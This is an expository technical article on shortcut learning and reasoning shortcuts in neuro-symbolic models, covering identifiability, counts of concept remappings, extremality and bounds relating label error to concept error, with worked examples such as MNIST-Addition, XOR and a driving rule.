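# Reasoning shortcuts: when models learn solutions that fit the training data but not the intended concept

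## What a model can represent, what the data determine, and what training finds

In machine learning, a shortcut is a learned solution that does well on the training data but is not the one the designer intended. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them. In reasoning tasks, the designer usually wants the model either to attach the right meaning to what it perceives (the intended concept) or to follow a particular step-by-step method (the intended procedure). A model can fail at either and still get nearly all the answers right. This happens for more than one reason, and how to prevent it depends on the reason.

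### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in an image or a sentence as a list of numbers and transforms the list through a series of layers to produce a prediction. Training begins with random weights and a set of examples labeled with the correct answers. The training loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this many times. The loss usually depends only on the final predictions, so two networks that compute the same predictions in different ways have the same loss.

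Most current language models are transformers, which turn each symbol of the input into a vector (a list of numbers) and add a second vector that encodes the symbol's position. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. For each position, the attention step scores how relevant the other positions are, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and averages the other positions' information in those proportions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, so a ten-layer transformer moves information between positions ten times in a single pass, whether the input has twenty symbols or two thousand.

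Researchers normally check what a network has learned by testing it on a randomly held-out part of the data. This is an in-distribution test, because the same process produced the training and test examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different process, and the difference between the two processes is a distribution shift. Some shifts introduce cases outside the support, which is the set of cases that occur in training with non-zero probability. Longer inputs are the usual example. Others only change how often familiar cases occur. A model that carried out the intended procedure exactly would score the same under both kinds of shift.

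### Three questions about stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned where stars appear and nothing useful about their shape.

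The first question is whether any setting of the weights would have made this network classify by shape. This is a question of expressivity, which Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, define as the question of which functions some parameter setting computes. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) restates the standard result that a big enough feed-forward network can compute any function from a list of yes-or-no values, such as the pixels of a black-and-white picture, to a yes or no. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers. For any function from sequences to sequences, some transformer approximates it, though the number of layers may have to grow exponentially with the length of the input. Both results establish that suitable weights exist but leave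 open whether training ever finds them.

The intended solution is identifiable if it is the only one that reaches the best possible training score, even with unlimited data of the same kind. It is not identifiable in the stars and moons task, where Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules work: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. A million more pictures with the same arrangement would still fit all three. Adding pictures with stars in new corners would eliminate the location rule, and randomising the sizes would eliminate pixel counting.

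When several solutions fit the training data, the one that gradient descent finds depends on the model's inductive bias, the set of assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this bias to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. They note that a convolutional network trained on the same data could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture.

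Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a network with weights $\theta$ over the training distribution. Expressivity means that some $\theta^*$ computes the intended solution. Identifiability means that every $\theta$ with $R(\theta) = \min R$ computes it, including its intermediate concepts. Learned behaviour is the behaviour of the one $\hat\theta$ that a training run returns.

Sometimes even $\hat\theta$ depends partly on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared models whose training differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights. The models came from vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction. They did equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary test sets miss.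 D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data.

Training can also fail to find a solution that the model can represent, even when the data are sufficient. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even. Kövér and colleagues explain that weights that compute parity exist, yet transformers fail to learn it in practice. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on strings of eight bits. With 65,536 training examples, its accuracy on those same examples ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% over five runs, while guessing gives about 50%. Only 256 different strings of eight bits exist, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure. The network had not learned a shortcut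 either, because a shortcut would fit the training data.

A model can follow the nesting of a string with one kind of bracket by counting the opening and closing brackets, and a short counting program translates directly into transformer weights that work at every length. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 32 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding with five runs each. Only one of the 135 runs held up at every length tested. So training can find a solution that behaves like the hand-built one, but it rarely does. The same paper compares seven theories of what transformers can do. Under the two most permissive theories, 17 of 19 tasks count as easy, but these predictions matched the outcome of in-distribution training on only 10 of the 19. Some mismatch is expected, because "easy" may mean only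 that the theory doesn't rule the task out. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy.

These were small networks that had to answer in a single pass. The large language model GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to length 128 when allowed to write out intermediate reasoning. For single-pass networks, the pattern extends well beyond parity and brackets. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites many studies in which functions built by chaining simpler ones were easy to express in a transformer but hard to learn by gradient descent.

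### Ties and near misses

On the training distribution, a wrong solution can score better than the intended one, exactly as well, or slightly worse.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a case in which a shortcut may fit the training distribution better than the intended solution. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, and a network trained to diagnose such lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case a model that ignored them would do worse on the training distribution. This cannot happen in most reasoning tasks, because the intended procedure generates the labels (for example, by adding two digits). A wrong solution can therefore only match the intended one's accuracy or fall slightly short of it.

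Ties are easiest to see in a neuro-symbolic predictor, which has two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, maps a raw input such as an image to concepts, and an inference layer derives the label from those concepts by symbolic rules. The training data normally include the labels but not the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that must add two handwritten digits. It has only two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A model that reads every digit correctly fits both examples, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 is 9 and 1 + 4 is 5.

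Here more digit pairs would expose the misreading. But some ties remain even with every possible example, as when a driving model confuses pedestrians with red lights under a rule that says to stop for either. Marconato and colleagues stress that such errors can persist when the training set is exhaustive and free of noise and the rules are correct and complete. The stars and moons tied because the data lacked certain pictures, whereas the driving model's confusion persists with no pictures missing because the loss does not measure whether the concepts are correct.

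*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that the language model BERT can, with the right weights, solve a family of logic puzzles perfectly. Trained BERT models scored close to 100% on puzzles sampled the same way as their training data, but their accuracy dropped sharply on puzzles sampled differently from the same family. Every puzzle in the family had some chance of appearing in the training data, so the exact procedure would have scored slightly higher than the solution training found, which was easier to reach.

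If a shortcut fits the training distribution exactly as well as the intended concept, more examples of the same kind cannot separate the two, however good the optimiser. That takes new information, such as labels for some of the concepts or a second task that uses them differently. If the shortcut fits slightly less well, the training distribution already contains the information needed, and the remedy is to change the architecture, the choice of examples, the loss or the length of training. It is hard to tell from a test score which case applies, because a shortcut of the second kind may err so rarely that a finite test set contains none of its errors.

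### How the term acquired its meanings

Researchers in question answering used the phrase "reasoning shortcut" before it had a formal definition. People wrote the questions in the HotpotQA dataset so that each would need facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question is, in effect, what the football body IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A model is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then look up his award. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, noticed that a model could skip the first step because only one sentence in the supplied documents mentioned an IFFHS vote in 1992. They found this kind of shortcut in 26 of the 50 questions they sampled from those that link two articles through a shared entity.

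To test whether models relied on keyword search, Jiang and Bansal added decoy documents, such as one in which the IFFHS named somebody else the world's best defender. The decoys didn't change the correct answer, but a keyword search would now find two candidates. A standard model's exact-match score, the percentage of answers identical to the reference, fell from 42.32 to 26.67. Decoys make any reading task harder, so this drop alone is weak evidence that the model relied on keyword search. Stronger evidence came when they also trained the model to point to the sentences that supported its answer. Its score without decoys barely changed (43.12), but its score with decoys rose to 34.00, as we would expect if the first model had often skipped a reasoning step.

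A year later, Geirhos and colleagues named the wider phenomenon "shortcut learning". The term brought together problems that had separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. They defined a shortcut by its test performance, as a decision rule that performs well in distribution and fails out of distribution. The definition covers both vision and language. One of their examples is BERT on a test of argument comprehension, where the presence of the word "not" was enough to beat chance.

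The formal definition of a reasoning shortcut dates from 2023. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, studied models that learn a series of tasks with shared concepts. They proved that such a model reaches the maximum likelihood (the best possible training score) exactly when its concepts satisfy the rules on every training example, which they can do without being the true concepts. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, then linked the phenomenon to the optima of the loss function. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, defined a reasoning shortcut as a concept extractor that attains the maximum likelihood on the training set while its concepts differ from the true ones. They deliberately exclude wrong concepts with a lower likelihood because better training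 or more examples could ideally remove them, although the parity runs show that this can fail in practice. The definition is still in use. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) opens with a small addition puzzle in which a model can swap the digits 1 and 2 and still satisfy every constraint.

In the 2019 sense, a model that takes a reasoning shortcut leaves out a step of the reasoning, as when it answers the Schmeichel question by keyword. In the 2023 sense, a neuro-symbolic model applies all its rules correctly, but to concepts that do not mean what their names suggest. From here on, "reasoning shortcut" has only the 2023 sense, and "shortcut" alone means any learned solution that does well on the training distribution but is not the intended one.

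### What goes wrong, and when

A shortcut often does no harm until conditions change. Marconato and colleagues say in their overview that reasoning shortcuts are no problem for someone who only needs accurate labels that obey the rules. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. The digit model that reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 would fail in a similar way if someone reused its concepts for multiplication, because it would return 18 instead of 20 for 4 × 5.

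The model's explanations, however, are wrong even on the training examples, where its answers are all correct. Given images of a 4 and a 5, it would output the correct sum, 9, but label the digits as 3 and 6. This is the more serious fault for anyone who chose a neuro-symbolic model because its reasoning can be inspected.

Ordinary testing is a weak defence against either problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that in-distribution validation is not a reliable way to choose a model for use on data from a different distribution. It also warns that when several solutions fit the data, a model may do well on one out-of-distribution test by accident and fail on the next.

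## How correct answers can leave concepts undetermined

The training loss of a neuro-symbolic predictor usually scores only the label, so it cannot distinguish between two sets of concepts that lead to the same label. The number of wrong solutions this allows depends on the task, and in small tasks we can count them exactly.

### From an image to a label

In a simplified driving task, the input is a dashcam image, and the concepts are three yes-or-no facts about it: whether it shows a green light, a red light or a pedestrian. The rule is that the label is "stop" if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and "go" otherwise. A concept vector gives a value for each concept, such as "red light, no pedestrian, no green light", so there are eight possible vectors.

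The concept extractor turns the image into a probability for each concept. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' overview, these are 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. If the network treats the concepts as independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of any concept vector. The inference layer then adds up the probabilities of the vectors from which the rule derives "stop". Green lights make no difference to this rule, which leaves three cases: a red light and a pedestrian (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), a red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) and a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The total is 0.92, so the car stops.

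Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for a concept vector, $y$ for a label and $K$ for the rules. The calculation is then

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\, p(c \mid x).$$

The expression $(c,y) \models K$ means that $c$ and $y$ together satisfy the rules. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they do and 0 when they don't, and $Z_x$ makes the label probabilities sum to 1. In the examples below, the rules assign exactly one label to every concept vector, so $Z_x$ is 1.

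Training adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of this probability for the correct label, averaged over the examples. If the image above really shows a pedestrian and no red light, the correct label is still "stop", so training pushes 0.92 closer to 1. A small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times that increase, because a red light changes the answer only when there is no pedestrian, and the network gives that a probability of 0.8. The same increase in the pedestrian probability raises the probability of "stop" by only 0.1 times the increase. Training therefore pushes harder towards the red light, which is the wrong concept, and reinforces the network's mistake.

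The sum becomes hard to compute as the number of concepts grows, since 21 yes-or-no concepts already make about two million vectors. Four well-studied designs use the rules in different ways. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, computes the sum exactly in both training and prediction, using a compact circuit that it compiles from the rules. The Semantic Loss uses the same sum only as a training penalty, and a neural network predicts the label directly at test time. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the extractor to make the rules as true as possible. Abductive Learning takes the concept vectors that would produce the correct label, picks the one closest to the network's prediction, and trains the network on it as if it were the true one.

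The choice among these designs has little effect on which shortcuts exist. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that if an extractor assigns all its probability to one concept vector for each input, and those concepts give the correct label on every training example, it is optimal for DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The designs do differ when the extractor spreads its probability across several concept vectors.

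### Pedestrians and red lights

Without green lights, the driving task has four concept vectors: neither, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. The rule gives "go" for "neither" and "stop" for the other three. A model that swaps the two concepts predicts a red light when there is only a pedestrian, and a pedestrian when there is only a red light, but it still stops every time it should. So does a model that predicts a red light whenever either one is present and never predicts a pedestrian. In general, a model can map each of the three "stop" situations to any of the three "stop" vectors. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from images to concepts that always produce the right action, and 26 of them get the concepts wrong.

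The error becomes visible when someone reuses the concepts under a different rule. For example, an autonomous ambulance might be allowed to cross red lights in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. If a person steps out, a model that classifies pedestrians as red lights will detect a red light and no pedestrians, so the new rule will output "go".

Marconato and colleagues looked for the same problem in BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They trained DeepProbLog on the action labels alone and measured F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds (100 is perfect). The model scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. For some actions, it mapped every true concept vector to the same learned vector. An extractor they trained directly on concept labels scored lower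 on actions, at 64.8, but reached 60.3 on concepts, so the concepts can be recognized more accurately from these images. Because DeepProbLog's action score was also far from perfect, some of its concept errors may be ordinary mistakes. The gap of about 21 points between the two models' concept scores is therefore better evidence of shortcuts than DeepProbLog's low concept score alone.

### Adding digits

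The digit-adding model from the previous section solves a tiny version of MNIST-Addition, a standard test in this field. Its training set has only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Assume that one network reads each picture separately. Write $a(d)$ for the digit it reports when it sees a $d$. To fit the training set, it only has to satisfy

$$a(4) + a(5) = 9, \qquad a(3) + a(2) = 5.$$

The correct reading does this, but so does the one that turns 2 into 4, 3 into 1, 4 into 3 and 5 into 6. $a(4)$ can be any digit from 0 to 9 if $a(5) = 9 - a(4)$, and $a(3)$ can be any digit from 0 to 5 if $a(2) = 5 - a(3)$. That gives 10 × 6 = 60 readings of these four digits, 59 of them wrong.

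Adding two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, eliminates all 59 wrong readings. The first requires $2a(5) = 10$, so $a(5) = 5$, and the original sum 4 + 5 = 9 then gives $a(4) = 4$. The second gives $a(3) = 3$, and 3 + 2 = 5 then gives $a(2) = 2$.

Even a large dataset can leave wrong readings open if it covers few pairs of digits. MNIST-EvenOdd, which Marconato and colleagues built for this purpose, has 6,720 training examples but covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Half of these pairs contain only even digits and half only odd ones. The even pairs give the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the network reads 0 as some digit $t$, these equations force it to read 6 as $6 - t$, 4 as $4 + t$, 8 as $8 - t$ and 2 as $2 + t$. The results are all valid digits for any $t$ from 0 to 5. With $t = 1$, for example, 0 becomes 1, 2 becomes 3, 4 and 6 both become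 5, and 8 becomes 7. The odd digits also have six possible readings, which makes 36 in total. (The paper's appendix gives 49, but only 36 satisfy all eight equations.)

With any value of $t$ other than 0, a model misreads every even digit, so a model that takes a shortcut here should get almost all its concepts wrong. The measured F1 scores match this prediction. The Semantic Loss model scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, the Logic Tensor Network scored 98.1 and 0.3, and DeepProbLog scored 85.1 and 0.1.

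### The XOR of two bits

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so the concept vectors 00 and 11 have the label 0, and 01 and 10 have the label 1. Suppose the network takes both bits together as input and all four combinations occur in training. It could map each of the four true vectors to any of four learned vectors, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible maps.

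A map gives correct labels if it sends 00 and 11 to vectors with the label 0, and 01 and 10 to vectors with the label 1. Each true vector has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 valid maps. One leaves every vector unchanged, and the other 15 are reasoning shortcuts. One shortcut sends 00 and 11 to 00, and 01 and 10 to 01. Its first learned bit is always 0 and its second is always the correct label, so the extractor has already computed the XOR and the rules only return the second bit.

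Now suppose the same network processes each bit separately. It can do only four things with a bit: keep it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. A constant output makes the two learned bits equal, so the label would always be 0, which is wrong for 01 and 10. Keeping the bits is the intended solution. Flipping also works, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. Flipping is therefore the only shortcut left, and more examples can't remove it because the training set already contains every case.

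With three bits, XOR becomes parity, and flipping all three bits changes the label. A single network applied to each bit separately therefore has no shortcut in this task. For a network that sees the three bits together, Marconato, Teso and Passerini counted $4^4 \cdot 4^4 = 65{,}536$ optimal maps. They trained DeepProbLog on all eight combinations, and it learned one of the incorrect maps. Marconato and colleagues then repeated the test with DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, training new models until each method had produced 30 that fit the labels almost perfectly. All of these models learned shortcuts. When the network processed each bit separately, no model did. The networks received the bits as numbers, so difficulty recognising images cannot explain the errors.

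### The definition and the count

The examples have a common form. Let $g$ be the true concept vector behind an input, and let $\beta$ be the function that takes a concept vector to its label under the rules. The concept remapping $\alpha$ takes each true vector to the learned one. For an extractor $f$, it is the average prediction over all inputs that show $g$:

$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(x \mid g)}\,[f(x)].$$

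Here $p^*(x \mid g)$ is the distribution of inputs with the concepts $g$, such as all the ways people write a 4 followed by a 5. The theory assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. The intended remapping is the identity, which leaves every concept unchanged.

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a remapping that meets three conditions. It is not the identity, some extractor that the model can learn produces it, and it gives the correct label for every concept vector in the support of the training distribution:

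$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for all } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G).$$

The definition puts no condition on vectors outside the support, so a model that identifies every training combination correctly but misidentifies an unseen one also has a reasoning shortcut.

A remapping is deterministic if it sends each true vector to one learned vector with certainty. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of deterministic remappings that the model can learn, the number of deterministic shortcuts is

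$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \Big\} - 1.$$

The large wedge means "and", so a remapping counts only if it gives the correct label for every vector in the support. The final $-1$ subtracts the identity, so shortcuts exist if the count is above zero. The overview says at one point that the count must be "greater than 1", but this is a slip, since that threshold would suit the 2023 version of the formula, which did not subtract the intended solution.

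If the extractor can learn any remapping and every concept vector occurs in training, there is a shorter formula. Let $C_y$ be the set of concept vectors with the label $y$. Each of its $|C_y|$ members can go to any member of the same set, so the number of shortcuts is

$$\prod_{y} |C_y|^{|C_y|} - 1,$$

a product that Marconato, Teso and Passerini derived before the general version. XOR gives $2^2 \cdot 2^2 - 1 = 15$, and the driving rule with two concepts gives $3^3 \cdot 1^1 - 1 = 26$. For MNIST-Addition with all 100 pairs of digits and a network that sees both pictures at once, the result is about $5 \times 10^{78}$. Such a network can read a pair of fives as 4 and 6, so the sum 5 + 5 = 10 no longer fixes anything. In BDD-OIA, the choice between moving forward and stopping alone has $7^7 \cdot 280^{280}$ optimal remappings, a number with 692 digits.

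These numbers describe what the data allow, but they are a poor guide to what training will find. Marconato and colleagues also used all 100 pairs of digits to train networks that take both pictures as input. Among models that fit the sums almost perfectly, 96.7% of those trained with DeepProbLog had a shortcut, as did 82.9% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. A random choice among $5 \times 10^{78}$ solutions would in practice never land on the intended one, but about one in six of the Semantic Loss models learned it, so gradient descent must favour some solutions over others.

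### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues identify four causes of reasoning shortcuts from the general formula: the rules, the support, the training objective and the family of remappings that the model can learn. Remedies work by changing at least one of these.

The rules enter through $\beta$. With two yes-or-no concepts, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule $y = 2c_1 + c_2$ gives the four concept vectors the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each label corresponds to a single vector, so no shortcut exists if all four vectors occur in training. Under the driving rule, "$c_1$ or $c_2$", three of the vectors have the same label, and there are 26 shortcuts.

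Every concept vector in the support adds an equation that a remapping must satisfy, which is why two well-chosen sums reduced the 60 readings of four digits to one. But the rules limit how much extra coverage can help. In the driving and XOR tasks, the support already provides every possible equation, and shortcuts still satisfy them all.

The training objective determines which remappings are optimal. If the objective is the likelihood of the labels, a remapping is optimal when it gets every label right. An additional objective can exclude some of these remappings. Suppose the model must also redraw the pictures from its concepts. Reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gets the original two sums right, but it would no longer be optimal, because a "4" could be redrawn as either a 2 or a 5. Reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 would still be optimal, because it keeps the four digits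 distinct.

The set $\mathcal{A}$ depends on the design of the extractor. In the XOR task, applying the same network to each bit separately cut the candidates from 256 to 4 and the shortcuts from 15 to 1, without changing the data or the rule. In MNIST-Addition, applying the same network to each picture separately removes all the shortcuts if every pair of digits occurs in training, because pairs of equal digits require $a(d) + a(d) = 2d$, and so $a(d) = d$.

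### When a count of zero is enough

The formula counts only deterministic remappings, but a network can also split its probability between several concept vectors. Given an image with a pedestrian and no red light, a driving model might assign a probability of 1 to the red light and 0.5 to the pedestrian. Both of the possible vectors mean "stop", so the model predicts the correct label with certainty even though it is wrong about the light and unsure about the pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues proved that under probabilistic logic, any mixture of optimal solutions is also optimal. Two deterministic solutions therefore imply infinitely many mixed ones, although networks that treat the concepts as independent can't represent all of them.

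Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved that mixed shortcuts cannot exist without deterministic ones, provided that the inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality. For fixed rules, this means that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, every predictor that reaches the maximum likelihood has learned the intended concepts. Like the count of deterministic shortcuts, the theorem assumes that inputs determine concepts and concepts determine labels. It also assumes unlimited data.

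Extremality concerns pairs of concept vectors $c$ and $c'$ with different most likely labels. Let $p_y(c)$ be the probability that the inference layer gives to the label $y$ when the extractor is certain of $c$. Let $p_y(\lambda, c, c')$ be the same probability when the extractor gives $\lambda$ to $c$ and $1 - \lambda$ to $c'$. The condition is that for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1,

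$$\max_y p_y(\lambda, c, c') < \max\Big(\max_y p_y(c),\ \max_y p_y(c')\Big).$$

This condition means that if an extractor divides its probability between vectors with different labels, the label is always less certain. In MNIST-Addition, if DeepProbLog gives the digits 0 and 1 a probability of 0.7 and the digits 0 and 2 a probability of 0.3, then the sums 1 and 2 get those same probabilities, and neither is certain. An inference layer that kept only the most probable vector would break the condition. It would be certain of the sum 1 even if the extractor left 30% of its probability on the wrong digits.

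The inequality has to be strict. Bortolotti and colleagues write it as "at most", but when the rules fix the label, the right-hand side is 1, so the weaker version would exclude nothing, since no probability can exceed 1. Marconato and colleagues use the strict inequality in their overview, and report that the condition holds for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, and for Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

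The theorem has a short proof for DeepProbLog with an unrestricted extractor. The probability of a label is the total probability of the concept vectors that produce it, so the correct label can have probability 1 only if every vector with nonzero probability produces it. Suppose that for some true vector $g$, the extractor gives nonzero probability to a different vector $c$. Then the remapping that sends $g$ to $c$ and leaves every other vector unchanged would also give only correct labels. This remapping would be a deterministic shortcut, which contradicts the assumption that there are none.

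But an unrestricted extractor rarely meets the assumption. The count is zero only if every concept vector occurs in training and no two share a label, which fails even for XOR and addition. The theorem is more useful when the extractor's design or an extra training objective reduces the possible remappings.

### What shortcuts leave intact and what they damage

A model that learns a reasoning shortcut still labels the training distribution accurately and complies with the rules. DeepProbLog assigns zero probability to any label that would break the rules given the concepts it predicts, but this guarantees only that the label is consistent with those concepts, which may be wrong. The ambulance predicts a clear road, so it drives at the person without breaking its rule about pedestrians as applied to that prediction.

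Learned concepts can fail when reused, even if the rule stays the same and only the data change. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' work on models that learn a series of tasks, a model must decide whether two objects have the same colour. The objects in the first task are grey or red, and those in the second are green or blue. If the model never has to compare objects across the tasks, it can solve both with only two colour concepts, one for grey and green and another for red and blue. If a later task pairs a grey object with a green one, the model will then call them the same colour.

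Shortcuts undermine both the model's explanations and formal verification. An explanation may name a red light when the car has stopped for a pedestrian. A verifier can prove that a car stops whenever its concept "pedestrian" is true, but the concept extractor determines what that concept means. If the extractor has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", the proof is still valid, but it establishes that the car stops at red lights.

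## When labels are enough to recover the concepts

Counting shortcuts shows whether a model that predicts every label correctly could still have the wrong concepts. But real models make some label errors, and there are often too many possible remappings to list. Several groups have therefore looked for conditions that a designer can check before training, and for limits on how many concepts a model can get wrong if it gets few labels wrong.

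### What the rules alone can guarantee

In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) defined the shortcut risk, which measures the gap between a model's error on concepts and its error on labels. They derived an upper limit on this gap that depends on the number of training examples, the range of extractors the model can learn, and the complexity of the rules (knowledge complexity). Intuitively, stricter rules leave fewer wrong concepts to choose from. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, but if the label also gave their product, 20, only 4 and 5 would fit, in either order. In their experiments, the shortcut risk fell as the rules became more complex, both for Abductive Learning and for other neuro-symbolic methods.

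He and Li (2025) object in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that a small gap does not mean the concepts are correct, because a model that gets both labels and concepts wrong also has a small gap. They also prove that if even one label fits two concept vectors, an extractor that can give any output for any input can get every label right and still get concepts wrong. For inputs with that label, it can output the wrong one of the two vectors. If the labels are the sum and product of two digits, for example, it could read a 4 followed by a 5 as a 5 followed by a 4.

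The overview by Marconato and colleagues includes a stronger version, based on the work of Yang and colleagues, in which the label risk is zero and the concept risk has no upper limit. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, but a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true concepts tends to infinity as that probability approaches zero.

Both results assume an unrestricted extractor, which can read a 4 correctly in one pair and wrongly in another. A network that reads each picture separately cannot do this, so better guarantees are possible.

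### One network for every part

Suppose an input has $k$ parts, such as $k$ pictures of digits, and the same network reads each part separately. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found a simple test for this case. Imagine that all $k$ parts show the same concept $c$, and work out the label. The rule passes if different concepts always give different labels:

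$$\beta(c, \ldots, c) \neq \beta(c', \ldots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'.$$

Addition passes this test because no two digits have the same double, and multiplication passes because no two digits have the same square. The XOR of two bits fails because 00 and 11 both give 0. A model can therefore read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still predict every label correctly.

To see why passing the test helps, let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that a part shows concept $i$ and the network reads it as $j$. If the parts are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that all $k$ parts show $i$ and the network reads them all as $j$ is $E_{ij}^k$. The test guarantees a wrong label in that case. The label error $R_Y$ is therefore at least the sum of these probabilities over all pairs of different concepts. The concept error $R_C$ is the sum of the $E_{ij}$ themselves. With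 $n$ possible concepts, a standard inequality between sums and sums of powers gives

$$R_C \le \Big( \big(n(n-1)\big)^{k-1} R_Y \Big)^{1/k}.$$

So the concept error goes to zero as the label error does, but only as fast as the label error's $k$-th root. With two digits, this formula guarantees a concept error below 10% only if the model gets fewer than about one sum in 9,000 wrong, and with four digits, fewer than one in 7.3 billion.

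The number of training examples that suffices for a concept error below $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $n^{2k-2}/\varepsilon^k$, ignoring logarithmic terms and a factor for the flexibility of the network. For digits ($n = 10$) and a target error of 10%, this expression equals $10^4$ when $k = 2$ and $10^7$ when $k = 3$, and each further digit multiplies it by 1,000. The result also assumes that some network in the family gets every label right and that training finds one with no errors on the training labels.

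These numbers are a worst case over all rules that pass the test. Addition does much better because misreading one digit always changes the sum if the model reads the others correctly. With two digits, the probability of misreading the first and reading the second correctly is $R_C(1 - R_C)$, so the label error must be at least this large. If the model gets 1% of sums wrong, $R_C$ must be either below about 1.01% or above about 98.99%. The root formula rules out anything above 95%, so the model misreads at most about 1% of the digits. Wang and colleagues show that for rules like addition, the number of examples that is enough grows only as $1/\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Their result for addition doesn't cover multiplication, because misreading a 1 as a 2 doesn't change the product when the other digit is 0.

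Experiments also show that the worst case is far too pessimistic for sums. When Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers on weighted sums with known weights, the classifiers read more than 98% of digits correctly, even with ten digits per sum.

The assumption of independent parts is essential. MNIST-EvenOdd also uses addition and a single network for both pictures, yet it has shortcuts. Its training pairs are fixed combinations such as 0 and 6, so two equal digits never appear together, whereas independent draws would sometimes produce them. He and Li criticise the test because equal parts may not make sense in some tasks. Many real rules combine different kinds of facts, such as the colour of a traffic light and the presence of a pedestrian.

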